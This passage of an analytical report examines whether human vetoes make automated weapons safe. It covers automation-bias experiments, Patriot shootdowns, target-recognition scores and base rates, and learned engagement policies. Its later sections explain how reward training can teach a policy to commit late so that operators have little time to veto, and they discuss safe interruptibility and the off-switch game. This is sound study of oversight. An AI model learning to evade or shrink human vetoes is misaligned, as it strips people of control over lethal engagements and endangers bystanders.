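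*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on military users. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent.

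Those percentages understate the risk because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI.

Cadets' training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets and civilians were not randomly assigned to their groups. The civilians had also taken part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The experiment could not measure errors of omission because every piece of advice came with a prompt to reconsider, whereas the operator of a Patriot in automatic mode may have to interrupt an engagement without one.

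People still seem to be swayed by bad advice when the stakes are lethal, at least in simulations. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation. They reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

Some evidence also suggests that experiments on the general public exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their own work. Professional crews may therefore be less prone to the bias than these percentages suggest, though the Patriot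 operators of 2003 were also professionals, and the Army had trained them to trust the system.

### Too little trust

In the opposite failure, algorithm aversion, people reject good advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. If these figures are right, whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing than civilians to take good advice.

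But these figures probably exaggerate distrust, because they may count a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer as having rejected correct advice. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier rounds, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, so there were roughly 520 easier rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

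Kahn and colleagues also describe USS *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew acted against what the ship's computer showed. "Distrust" may be the wrong word, since the crew seems to have misread the data rather than rejected it. A clearer case would be an operator who knows the system has labeled a track as an incoming missile but holds fire because the system raised a false alarm the day before.

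### Losing the skill to judge

An operator with a sensible level of trust in the system can still fail to veto its mistakes after losing the ability to judge without it. In experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its errors after the researchers took the AI away. The errors did not decline as people continued without the AI, and they spread to ambiguous cases. The task did not involve weapons, but a crew that learns what a hostile track looks like mainly from the system's labels could pick up the system's mistakes in the same way, and would then be poor at catching them.

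Hawley writes that operators also gradually lose proficiency because they rarely control the system by hand. Airline pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls have the same problem. Simulators help, but it is hard to rehearse the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to intervene.

The right remedy depends on which of these failures a crew has. Warning operators that the software makes mistakes may reduce excessive trust, but it could make a distrustful crew more distrustful, and it doesn't help operators who can't tell a fighter from a missile without the software's label.

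### What training and displays can fix

After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley's team and the Army's air defense school tried a different way of training Patriot crews. Expert instructors led soldiers from an operational unit through deliberate practice, which means repeated work on difficult cases with feedback. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) calls the results positive but gives no error rates. The Army made more training equipment available to units but did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered more important.

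The Army also limits what training can do by regularly moving crews between jobs. Hawley says operators need several years of full-time work just to become competent.

Training also has to include machine errors, because crews who only ever see the system succeed have little reason to check it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training, but there are no published figures on how many more errors crews now catch.

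Changing the display can also help, sometimes by removing something. After the Tomahawk experiment, the designers dropped the recommendation from their next prototype and had the software list only the missiles that could reach the target. Cummings and Guerlain also cite a study of aircraft icing in which pilots given correct computer advice did better than those given none, but pilots given wrong advice did worse. That study's researchers recommended that displays present information about the situation rather than advice on what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

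Telling operators how well a system has performed in tests may also help, if they know how to use the information. Cadets in the 2025 experiment changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. The description made almost no difference for the comparable civilians. Designers should probably avoid giving targeting software a human face, since Holbrook and colleagues found that participants trusted the most humanlike of their virtual robots modestly more than the least humanlike.

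Operators need training as well as better displays. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* points out that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as airline pilots, and recommends standards for how well users must understand a system before they operate it.

### A forced pause or a second reviewer

Patriot crews improvised a pause in 2003 by keeping their launchers in standby. The Army later replaced this with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, so crews can ready the launchers without also giving permission to fire. Armed Forces Journal describes the change as a step back from fully automated engagement but does not compare errors before and after it.

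None of the experiments above tested a fixed delay. How much harm a delay would do depends on the threat. In the earlier illustrative cases, a ship had 66 seconds to spare against a slow sea-skimming missile and 2 seconds against a fast one. A compulsory five-second delay would be harmless in the first case but would make the ship fire too late in the second.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers have different information. Suppose one reviewer catches half of all mistaken engagements and a second catches half of the rest. Together they catch 75 percent. Now suppose 40 percent of the mistakes come from false tracks on a display both reviewers share, and neither can catch those. If each independently catches five in six of the other mistakes, one reviewer still catches half overall, but two catch only 58 percent. In the Navy F/A-18 shootdown, operators at two batteries and their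 command center all accepted the same false missile track.

In 2006, the Army tested something close to a second reviewer along with the new Patriot software. It added a fire coordination center, similar to the combat information center on an Aegis ship, to the battalion's command post so that decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van. The larger team had to show that it understood the situation better and could still decide in time. Hawley warned that poor crew training undermined the test, so the mistakes made during it are weak evidence against the center.

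### The case for letting the machine fire

People with full control also shoot down airliners and friendly aircraft, as the crews of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* did. A computer doesn't get frightened or misread a climbing aircraft as a descending one. If its rules are sound and its sensors work, it may make fewer mistakes than the people supervising it.

Vetoes also stop correct engagements. Suppose a system starts 1,000 engagements, 10 of them mistaken. If the operator vetoes 44 percent of the mistaken engagements and 2 percent of the correct ones, the vetoes stop about 4 mistaken engagements and 20 correct ones, so more than four in five vetoes are wrong. Whether the veto does more good than harm depends on the targets. Four mistaken shots at airliners could kill hundreds of people, but 20 unopposed missiles could also kill hundreds at a crowded base, unless another layer of defense stops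 them.

Hawley accepts that some attacks, such as a large salvo of ballistic missiles, require a high level of automation. He warns that operators who supervise too closely during such an attack can restrict the autonomy the system needs. He objects to crews trusting the system equally in every situation.

But a computer that makes fewer mistakes than a person on average can still make some that a person would easily catch. An operator may know that a helicopter is due back in two minutes, or that the radar has been producing false tracks all morning, even though nobody has entered either fact into the system. Operators can catch the computer's mistakes because they have this extra information, and they can't do so if they have only the computer's label to go on.

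Testers could find out whether a crew improves on the software alone by running the same recorded tracks with and without a trained crew, then counting the mistaken shots and missed missiles in each case. Hawley found that the Army paid too little attention to the crew's part when it tested systems. It classified soldier performance as a support issue, separate from system performance, and testers thought questionnaires could mostly cover it, but operators who are new to a system can't report dangers they don't know about.

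## Learned target recognition under an operator's veto

Learned target recognition is software, trained on examples, that labels objects in a sensor's image and scores each label. In the invented Aegis statement, whether a ship fires on a track depends on five written limits. With a trained model, it can depend on a single score. An operator with a veto then has to catch the model's mistakes, but can't tell from the score alone why the model applied a label.

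### From an image to an engagement

Suppose a loitering munition searches a road for tanks, and the operator holds a veto:

1. The camera takes an image in which a vehicle covers 40 by 20 pixels.
2. The model draws a box around the vehicle and calculates a number for each label that its engineers chose.
3. A formula turns these numbers into scores that add up to 100 percent.
4. The software compares the highest score with a threshold, say 90 percent.
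5. If the score is above the threshold, the operator's screen shows the box, the word "tank" and perhaps the score.
6. The operator can stop the attack. If nobody does, the munition dives.

The usual formula in the third step is called softmax:

*score of one label = e^(its number) ÷ sum of e^(number) over all labels*

If the network outputs 4.0 for tank, 1.0 for truck and 0.5 for bus, the softmax scores are 92.6, 4.6 and 2.8 percent, and the munition attacks. Because the softmax formula divides 100 percent among these three labels, the network also labels a combine harvester as a tank, a truck or a bus, sometimes with a high score. Engineers can add a label for "none of these", but they then need examples of everything else on the road. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which uses radar images of military vehicles,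 treats the highest softmax score only as an uncalibrated starting point.

Under a veto, the weapon may attack anything that scores above a preset threshold unless the operator stops it. Whoever sets the threshold therefore authorizes those attacks in advance, and this may be a commander rather than an engineer. Kahn and colleagues write that Israel's use of Lavender, software that proposed suspected combatants in Gaza as targets, appears to have reflected confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

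A wrong label can also bypass the requirement to engage aircraft manually. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the U.S. Army's manual now allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Crews may still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically, and usually do. If the software again mistook an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, as it did with the British Tornado, the system could engage the aircraft automatically.

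### What a captain can read in a written rule

A captain who reads the invented Aegis statement can see that only IFF protects the friendly fighter, and can correct this by lowering the ceiling from 1,000 to 500 feet. The ship would then spare the fighter even if its transponder failed, and would still fire on a missile at 30 feet. A score does not list conditions that the captain could check and correct in this way.

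| The captain's question | Written conditions | A score of 93 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this track qualify? | It met five stated limits | The number doesn't show the reason |
| When would a friendly jet qualify? | When it meets the other four limits and its IFF fails | Testers have to try many examples |
| What can I adjust? | Any one limit | The threshold, which affects every kind of object at once |
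| What did the last update change? | The edited line | Possibly every score |

Written rules can also be flawed. In 2003, Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, but the British inquiry could read them and recommend narrower ones. When a trained model makes a mistake, investigators can rerun the image and alter parts of it to see what changes the score, but this gives them only clues about the cause, not a specific rule to correct.

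A captain can combine the model's score with written limits. A doctrine statement could require a score above 90 percent, a height below 500 feet and a heading toward the ship. The model could then rule out some targets that meet the written limits, but it could not add any that fall outside them. This combination works well for missiles, which differ from most aircraft in speed and path. It helps much less on a road, where a tank and a bus can share the same speed, heading and location.

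### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Most objects near a weapon are not targets, which limits how much anyone can trust an alarm. In the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, Patriot engaged 9 Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Suppose, using invented rates, that recognition software raises an alarm for 99 percent of missiles and, wrongly, for 0.1 percent of friendly flights.

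*true alarms = 9 × 0.99 ≈ 9*

*false alarms = 41,000 × 0.001 = 41*

Only 9 of the 50 alarms, or 18 percent, are real. An operator who never used the veto would let the system fire at 41 friendly aircraft. Raising the threshold helps, at a price:

| Missiles detected | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Missiles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 8.9 | 41 | 18% | 0.1 |
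| 95% | 0.01% | 8.6 | 4.1 | 68% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.001% | 7.2 | 0.4 | 95% | 1.8 |

With the strictest setting, nearly every alarm is real, but about two missiles get through without one.

The calculation uses only error rates, so it applies equally to written rules and trained models. In 2003 Patriot, which used written rules, fired on two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,000 flights. Although that rate is low, Patriot engaged only nine real missiles, so about one in five of its known targets was friendly.

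The illustration may also understate the risk, because it counts each flight only once. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units, and many could observe the same aircraft. The Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft and warned that even very unlikely failures could lead to shootdowns.

In a heavier attack, a much larger share of the same software's alarms would be real. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles amid the same flights, the share would have been 96 percent. Operators therefore have more reason to trust an alarm during a raid than on a quiet night, even though the screen may show the same score.

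### Recognition software in recent tests

Few public test results exist for the recognition software in fielded weapons. The closest recent evidence comes from a European defense project. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 new images from military sites in France and Norway. The images had never been public, so no detector could have trained on them. They showed T-72 tanks, armored carriers, civilian cars and people, some partly hidden by trees or rain.

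The researchers scored each detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when the software finds most of the real objects with few false detections, across all thresholds. The best detector scored 29. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector reached 10 for small objects seen from the air, meaning those less than 32 by 32 pixels, such as the vehicle in the example above. For people who filled a large part of the picture, every detector scored at least 58 before retraining.

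Even these scores come from an easier task than a weapon would face. The detectors only had to find vehicles, without distinguishing a bus from a tank. Liezenga and colleagues note that a person would still have to judge whether the vehicle was a threat.

However, the scores understate what a military could achieve. None of the detectors had been trained on military images, and the newest date from 2024. Some detections also lost points despite being good enough for practical use, for example when the software's box around a tank left out the gun barrel. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

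They also retrained each detector on drone footage of Chinese cities, to see whether civilian pictures from the air would help.

| Detector | Seen from the air | Seen from the ground |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR (largest version) | 18.7 | 29.7 |
| The same, retrained | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| YOLO11 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| The same, retrained | 18.8 | 10.6 |

Retraining improved the detectors in the conditions it was meant for and made them worse in others. YOLO11 lost more than half its score on ground images. All the aerial images came from France and all the ground images from Norway, so snow and scenery may explain part of the difference. If a weapon's software changed this way between missions, an operator's sense of when to doubt it would be out of date. A large enough change could also require a new senior review under Directive 3000.09.

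Researchers have had similar trouble with synthetic-aperture radar, which builds a picture from a moving aircraft or satellite and works at night and through cloud. Most older test sets place the vehicle in the middle of the image, which makes recognition easier than it would be on a battlefield. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes a harder set, with 40 types of vehicle at varying positions in the frame. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists what recognition software still has to handle, including new types of target, different sensors, vehicles at odd angles and electronic jamming.

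An enemy can also deliberately create unfamiliar conditions, using camouflage, decoys or patterns that mislead the software. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports simulations in which AI models wrote software to follow a vehicle that an operator had already marked. The best model's software worked most of the time on a conspicuous parked car, but no model's software worked consistently when the vehicle was camouflaged or stood among decoys. Fielded systems may do better than newly written software in a simulation, but the same conditions are likely to cause them problems too.

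### What a 90 percent score is worth

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the label is right:

*share of correct labels among all objects that score s = s*

If a model gives 100 vehicles a tank score of 90 percent and 90 of them are tanks, the operator can read the score as a probability. But this holds only in conditions like those in which engineers checked the scores. In snow, the screen might still show 90 percent when only 60 of the 100 are tanks.

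A change in how common the targets are has the same effect, even if every image looks familiar. Suppose engineers calibrate a model on a set that is half missiles and half friendly aircraft. A score of 90 percent then means the image is nine times as typical of a missile as of a friendly aircraft. Over Iraq, the odds of a missile before looking at any image were 9 to 41,000. Multiplying by nine gives 81 to 41,000, so an image scored at 90 percent would have about a 0.2 percent chance of showing a missile. Engineers can correct for this if they know the real mix, but the mix changes by the hour in a war.

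Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the sample used to build and test a system. One response is to add a check that warns the operator when an image is unlike the training data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tried this with radar images of vehicles. The check compared each image with an artificially enlarged version of a standard image set and flagged 1 to 2 percent of the enlarged set as outliers. But for one model it flagged 66 to 75 percent of the images in the standard set, which the models on average classified very well. An operator who saw that warning on most correct labels would soon ignore it.

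Another response is to keep measuring calibration after the software enters service. The Pentagon funded work on this, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies the method to image classifiers to detect when their conditions have changed. The method requires someone to find out what the objects really were. Investigators can usually establish whether a friendly aircraft is missing after an air battle, but they may never learn whether a vehicle destroyed by a drone behind enemy lines was a tank or a tractor. CSIS recommends systematic analysis after each mission so that forces learn where their AI fails, and without such records nobody can tell how reliable its scores are.

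### The same image with a label attached

A veto adds safety only if the operator has some evidence that the model's mistake hasn't already spoiled. Take the 50 alarms over Iraq, of which 41 were false. Suppose one operator sees only the model's image and label, and rejects one false alarm in ten. About 37 friendly aircraft remain under attack. A second operator has the schedule of returning flights and a separate radar, and rejects nine in ten. About 4 remain. (Both figures assume that the operators stop no correct shots.)

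In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) tested how much a software label sways someone who can also see the object being labeled. Seventeen people took part in a virtual-reality drone flight. As each object on the ground came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if the software classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer, and the researchers had told them that the software made mistakes.

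In dim light, participants were right about 84 percent of the time overall, but only 43.5 percent of the time when the color was wrong, which is worse than guessing. Even their most confident answers were right only about 58 percent of the time when the color was wrong.

Baker and colleagues then combined the individual answers by computer, as if the participants had voted in teams. With correct colors, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 92 percent for pairs to 99 percent for teams of eight. With wrong colors, it fell from 47 to 43 percent because the participants had all seen the same misleading marker.

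The participants also wore sensors that recorded their brain activity. Before they answered, this activity differed between targets and other objects, even in people who then followed the wrong color. Baker and colleagues infer that these people had registered the right object and that the label overrode it. If so, asking operators for their own answer before showing the label might preserve some of that evidence, though it would take extra seconds.

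This experiment was small and compared right labels with wrong ones. It doesn't show how well the same people would have done in dim light without a label, so the darkness may have caused some of the errors. The best participants resisted the wrong labels much better than the average participant did.

The 2003 shootdown of the Navy F/A-18 was similar. A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, cited by Brookings, found that the operator approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". By that account, the operator had evidence and didn't use it, so a useful veto requires both independent evidence and an operator who checks it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control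 over AI-enabled decisions.

An operator looking at the same image can still catch some of the software's mistakes, because people and software tend to fail on different pictures. A pattern that fools a trained model may look absurd to a soldier, who can also notice a school bus stop or a line of refugees that the model has no label for. The operator's check helps most when the image is clear and there is time to study it, and least when there are only 800 gray pixels and two seconds to look, or when a decoy is good enough to fool people too.

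Giving the model more sources of data can make the operator's check less independent. If engineers add the IFF reply, the flight schedule and the second radar, the model's labels will probably improve, but an operator who then checks the IFF reply is checking information already included in the model's score. A designer could deliberately keep one source out of the model for the operator to use. This would make the model somewhat less accurate but the veto more useful, and whether that is a good trade depends on how reliably operators use the source.

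Moving an uncrewed platform closer to a possible threat can also provide new evidence. Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses report, recommends this kind of "tactical patience" over firing early in self-defense, because the military then risks losing a machine rather than killing a friendly crew. A drone over a road can often do this, but a ship facing a supersonic missile doesn't have time.

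### Fewer false alarms and more time for hard cases

The case for using a trained model is also strong. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent would remove 37 of the 41 false alarms over Iraq, as many as the well-informed operator caught, without anyone having to stay alert. If a trained model can achieve that where written rules can't, refusing to use it would lead to avoidable deaths.

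The amount of material to analyze is another reason to use software. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by the American policy group SCSP, argues that sensors now produce more imagery in a day than Cold War analysts processed in a year, and that no workforce can keep up. Kahn and colleagues cite a U.S. Army corps in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000.

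Speed and staffing figures don't measure accuracy. In older tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and it did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training images. Software has improved a great deal since then. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, its best model located outdoor photographs with a median error of 37 km, compared with 151 km for champion players of a geography game on a similar task. Software could therefore plausibly beat trained analysts at recognition on many military images, but the public tests don't yet demonstrate this.

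Good software would also give operators more time. An operator who faces 30 drones in 90 seconds has 3 seconds for each. If the software reliably settles 20 obvious cases, the operator has 9 seconds for each of the other ten. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) applies this idea in a policy for passing cases to a person. The policy is based on measurements of how often volunteers in a simulated combat task caught threats and raised false alarms at different workloads.

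The benefit depends on how the software scores its mistakes. If its wrong labels mostly have low scores, they fall among the ten cases that the operator examines. But if it gives a friendly drone a score of 98 percent, the drone is one of the 20 "obvious" cases that nobody examines. Such high-scoring mistakes are most likely in unfamiliar conditions. A commander could guard against them by having operators check a few high-scoring cases at random, or by sending every case to a person when the weather, location or enemy equipment differs from the training data.

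### Uncertainty displays and explanations

Tests in civilian work suggest that showing operators a model's uncertainty is not an easy improvement. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tried a tool that displayed the uncertainty of its forecasts, and only 5 of their 44 remarks on the subject were positive. One participant asked, "What is the difference between this forecast uncertainty and the forecast?" An air defense crew doesn't have the few minutes that someone planning hospital shifts can take to work that out.

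Hedged wording changes what people believe. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people rated an AI's messages in a task about placing objects on a board. On average, they put the AI's chance of being right at 77.6 out of 100 with ordinary wording and 56.1 with hedged wording. When the board was visible, the figure was 53.7, although people thought the AI sounded almost as confident as with ordinary wording. This fits the argument about independent evidence, since seeing the board lowered belief about as much as the AI's hedging did.

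Lowering an operator's belief in the model's answers helps only if belief falls more for wrong answers than for right ones. If hedging depends on the model's own confidence score, the operator will see no hedge when the model is confidently wrong.

*Eyes on the Mission* (2026) tested a different approach, using an eye tracker and an adaptive display to guide people's attention during a simulated drone mission, and their performance improved. The sample was small and consisted mostly of students with military training, and the performance measure still needs validation. The researchers also warn that a visual cue can't work if it appears outside the person's field of view. Such a display could help an operator notice an engagement in time to veto it, but it wouldn't help them judge whether the target's label is right.

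Explanations are meant to help with that judgment, for example by highlighting the part of the image that raised the score. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs prompted people to check the software's output for themselves. They also warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A highlighted gun barrel gives the operator something specific to examine, but if the barrel belongs to a decoy, the explanation makes the wrong label look better supported.

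## Learned decisions about what to engage and when

A learned engagement policy is software trained with rewards or examples to decide whether to attack a target, with which weapon and when. This is a separate task from identifying the target, such as labeling a vehicle "tank, 93 percent". Aegis makes engagement decisions using a doctrine statement, and Patriot uses a queue ranked by a written formula. A learned policy can handle combinations of threats that nobody wrote a rule for, but training can also change when the software commits to a shot, and therefore how long an operator has to stop it.

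### Pairing weapons with targets

Weapon-target assignment is the task of dividing interceptors among incoming threats within limits of geometry and time. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method always finds the best answer and stays fast as the numbers grow. With 4 weapons and 50 drones, there are 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible assignments at any moment, and the best one now may leave a weapon pointing the wrong way two seconds later. Real systems often use rules of thumb, such as shooting at the closest drone first.

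Reinforcement learning replaces the rule of thumb with trial and error. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained software to defend three zones with four weapons against a swarm of 50 explosive drones. The method has four parts:

- The state is what the software receives: noisy drone positions, estimates of their explosive power, where each weapon points and whether it is ready.
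- The action is one drone for each weapon, chosen again at every time step (a tenth of a second).
- The reward is zero unless a drone gets through. Each impact then costs the drone's explosive power times the value of the zone it hits.
- The policy is the mapping from states to actions, here a neural network with two layers of 64 units.

At first, the policy chooses almost at random. After each batch of simulated attacks, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the network so that actions followed by a higher reward become more likely. Palmas trained the policy for 80 million steps, about three months of simulated time, then compared it with a hand-written rule in 500 attacks. Average damage was 40.7 percent of the possible maximum with the learned policy and 52.1 percent with the rule.

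The rule was a weak baseline, though. For each drone, it divides the distance to each zone by the zone's value and radius, adds up the results and gives priority to the drone with the lowest total. As printed, the formula weights distance from the least valuable zone ten times as heavily as distance from the most valuable one, so the rule mostly gives priority to protecting the wrong place. A better rule might perform much closer to the network. Anyone who has the formula can also find the mistake easily, whereas a similar mistake in the network would be spread over tens of thousands of numbers.

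Everything that flies in this simulation is hostile, so the policy never had to learn to spare anything. It learned to give up some zones to protect others. The three zones have values of 2, 5 and 10, so five hits on the first count as much as one hit of the same size on the third. If people work in the first zone, whoever chose those values decided how much protection those people get. The reward function is therefore part of the engagement authorization. A commander approves it in advance, as with a doctrine statement, but can't tell from it which drone the policy will choose.

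Palmas proposes using the policy to give operators a ranked list to approve or change. In the simulation, however, the drones start roughly 100 to 200 meters from their targets and fly at 10 to 30 meters per second, so an attack lasts about 3 to 20 seconds. An operator could accept or reject the whole list in that time, but could hardly check each shot.

### Simulated, flown and fielded

Most public work on learned engagement policies is research that has not been fielded. Palmas tested only in simulation, against drones that followed fixed paths, and leaves decoys, coordinated attackers and live trials to future work. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, which applies a large language model to weapon-target assignment, is also research.

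Adapting to an attack as it unfolds doesn't require learning. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) derives firing policies mathematically for defenders who can see the result of one shot before taking the next. It prescribes one policy for clearing an attack quickly or by a deadline and another for making the best use of a limited supply of interceptors, a choice that a captain could read from a short table.

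Learned software has advanced further in flying aircraft than in choosing targets. In 2023 the U.S. Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used it to fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in which neither jet fired weapons.

Trained software in service already recognizes targets and guides drones toward them. Above the level of individual drones, Ukraine's battlefield system Delta combines sensor feeds and tracks whose drone is where. CSIS expects such systems to "eventually" choose targets and weapons by themselves. Russia's V2U drone may already select targets by itself, but nobody has shown publicly that it, or any other weapon in service, does so with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

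### How training can shrink the veto

Suppose engineers train a policy against a simulated operator who can veto engagements. The policy receives a reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for anything else. It can announce an engagement early, which gives the operator time to check it, or commit at the last moment.

| | Announce early | Commit late |
|---|---|---|
| The operator vetoes | 50% | 10% |
| The remaining shots hit | 100% | 80% |
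| Average reward if a veto earns 0 | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Average reward if trainers leave vetoed trials out | 1.00 | 0.80 |

If a vetoed engagement earns a reward of 0, training favors committing late, even though late shots are less accurate. The operator then stops one engagement in ten instead of one in two. Nobody intended this, and the policy can learn it without representing an operator, because training reinforces whatever earned more reward. The stop button still works whenever someone presses it, so testing the button would not reveal the change.

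Rewarding every hit is part of the problem, because that includes hits on friendly aircraft. Suppose half of the tracks are friendly, the early vetoes stop exactly those, and every late veto is also correct. If only hits on enemies are rewarded, late commitment yields 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, which is less than announcing early yields.

But operators also veto real threats. Late commitment again earns the higher reward once fewer than about 69 percent of vetoes are correct, assuming that early vetoes still catch every friendly track and that the share of correct vetoes is the same early and late. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 engagements, fewer than 20 percent of vetoes were correct. A correct reward therefore protects the operator's ability to veto only if the simulated operator is good at choosing which engagements to veto.

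A simpler fix is to leave vetoed trials out of the reward, as in the last row of the table. Early announcement then earns 1.00 against 0.80. The LessWrong post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows with a small example that this can backfire. If we ignore the example's discount for delay, one action is worth 1/2 on average and the other is worth 1/3, because it leads to a reward of 2/3 half the time and to nothing otherwise. If a supervisor interrupts every trial that is heading for nothing, and the trainers delete those trials, the worse action appears to be worth 2/3 and the software switches to it.

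For a weapon, that would mean learning to start doubtful engagements because an operator stops the bad ones. Its training record would look excellent, but the bad engagements would go ahead when the operator was tired or the radio link was down.

### Interruptible agents

The veto example has the same structure as one in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). A warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for fetching them from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so going outside yields only 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

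Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it finally learns: it ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether that happens depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of an action:

*Q-learning: new estimate = reward + discount × value of the best next action*

*Sarsa: new estimate = reward + discount × value of the next action actually taken*

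At each step, both algorithms move their current estimate only part of the way toward the new one. After an early announcement, the best next action is to fire, which is worth 1. If the operator forces the weapon to hold fire, Q-learning still uses the value of firing in its update, while Sarsa uses the value of holding fire. With no discount, Q-learning values announcing early at 1.00 and committing late at 0.80. Sarsa arrives at 0.50 and 0.72, so it learns to commit late. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't, though a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

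The proof needs several assumptions, and some of them fit weapons badly:

- The simulator must treat the veto as a replacement of the software's action. If it treats the veto as an event in the world, like a target that disappears, Q-learning also learns that early announcements earn 0.50.
- The agent faces a finite number of situations, can get from any of them to any other, and tries every action in each of them again and again.
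- Some interruptions must fail to take effect early in training, because an agent that somebody always stops in a given situation can't learn what would have followed. Engineers can ignore a simulated operator's veto, but they can't do that with live weapons on a range.
- The reward is correct to begin with.

Palmas used PPO, an algorithm from another family, policy-gradient methods. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy, as these do, can easily be made safely interruptible. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, but a simple modification sometimes makes them so.

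Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared how common algorithms respond when a supervisor changes their actions. Some ignored the changes, while others tried, to varying degrees, to avoid those that lowered their reward. A contractor's choice of training algorithm, which would normally look like a technical detail, can therefore affect how much time an operator has to intervene. The problem is harder when several agents learn together, since interruptions may change the joint policy they learn (*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2017).

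Even a perfectly interruptible policy may leave the operator very little time to veto a shot, because the theory removes the incentive to avoid the operator but doesn't add one to allow time for a veto. Many weapons hit more often at short range, so suppose that late shots always hit and early ones hit 80 percent of the time. A policy that takes no account of vetoes then commits late.

### When waiting for the operator pays

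Other researchers have studied when a machine would do better by waiting for a person's answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. The robot aims to do what the human wants but is uncertain what that is.

Suppose a track is hostile with a probability of 80 percent. Attacking it is worth +1 if it is hostile and −2 if it is friendly, and holding fire is worth 0. Firing at once is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.40 on average. The value of waiting depends on the operator:

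| Operator | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Always right | 0.80 |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.44 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.32 |
| Vetoes half of all shots at random | 0.20 |

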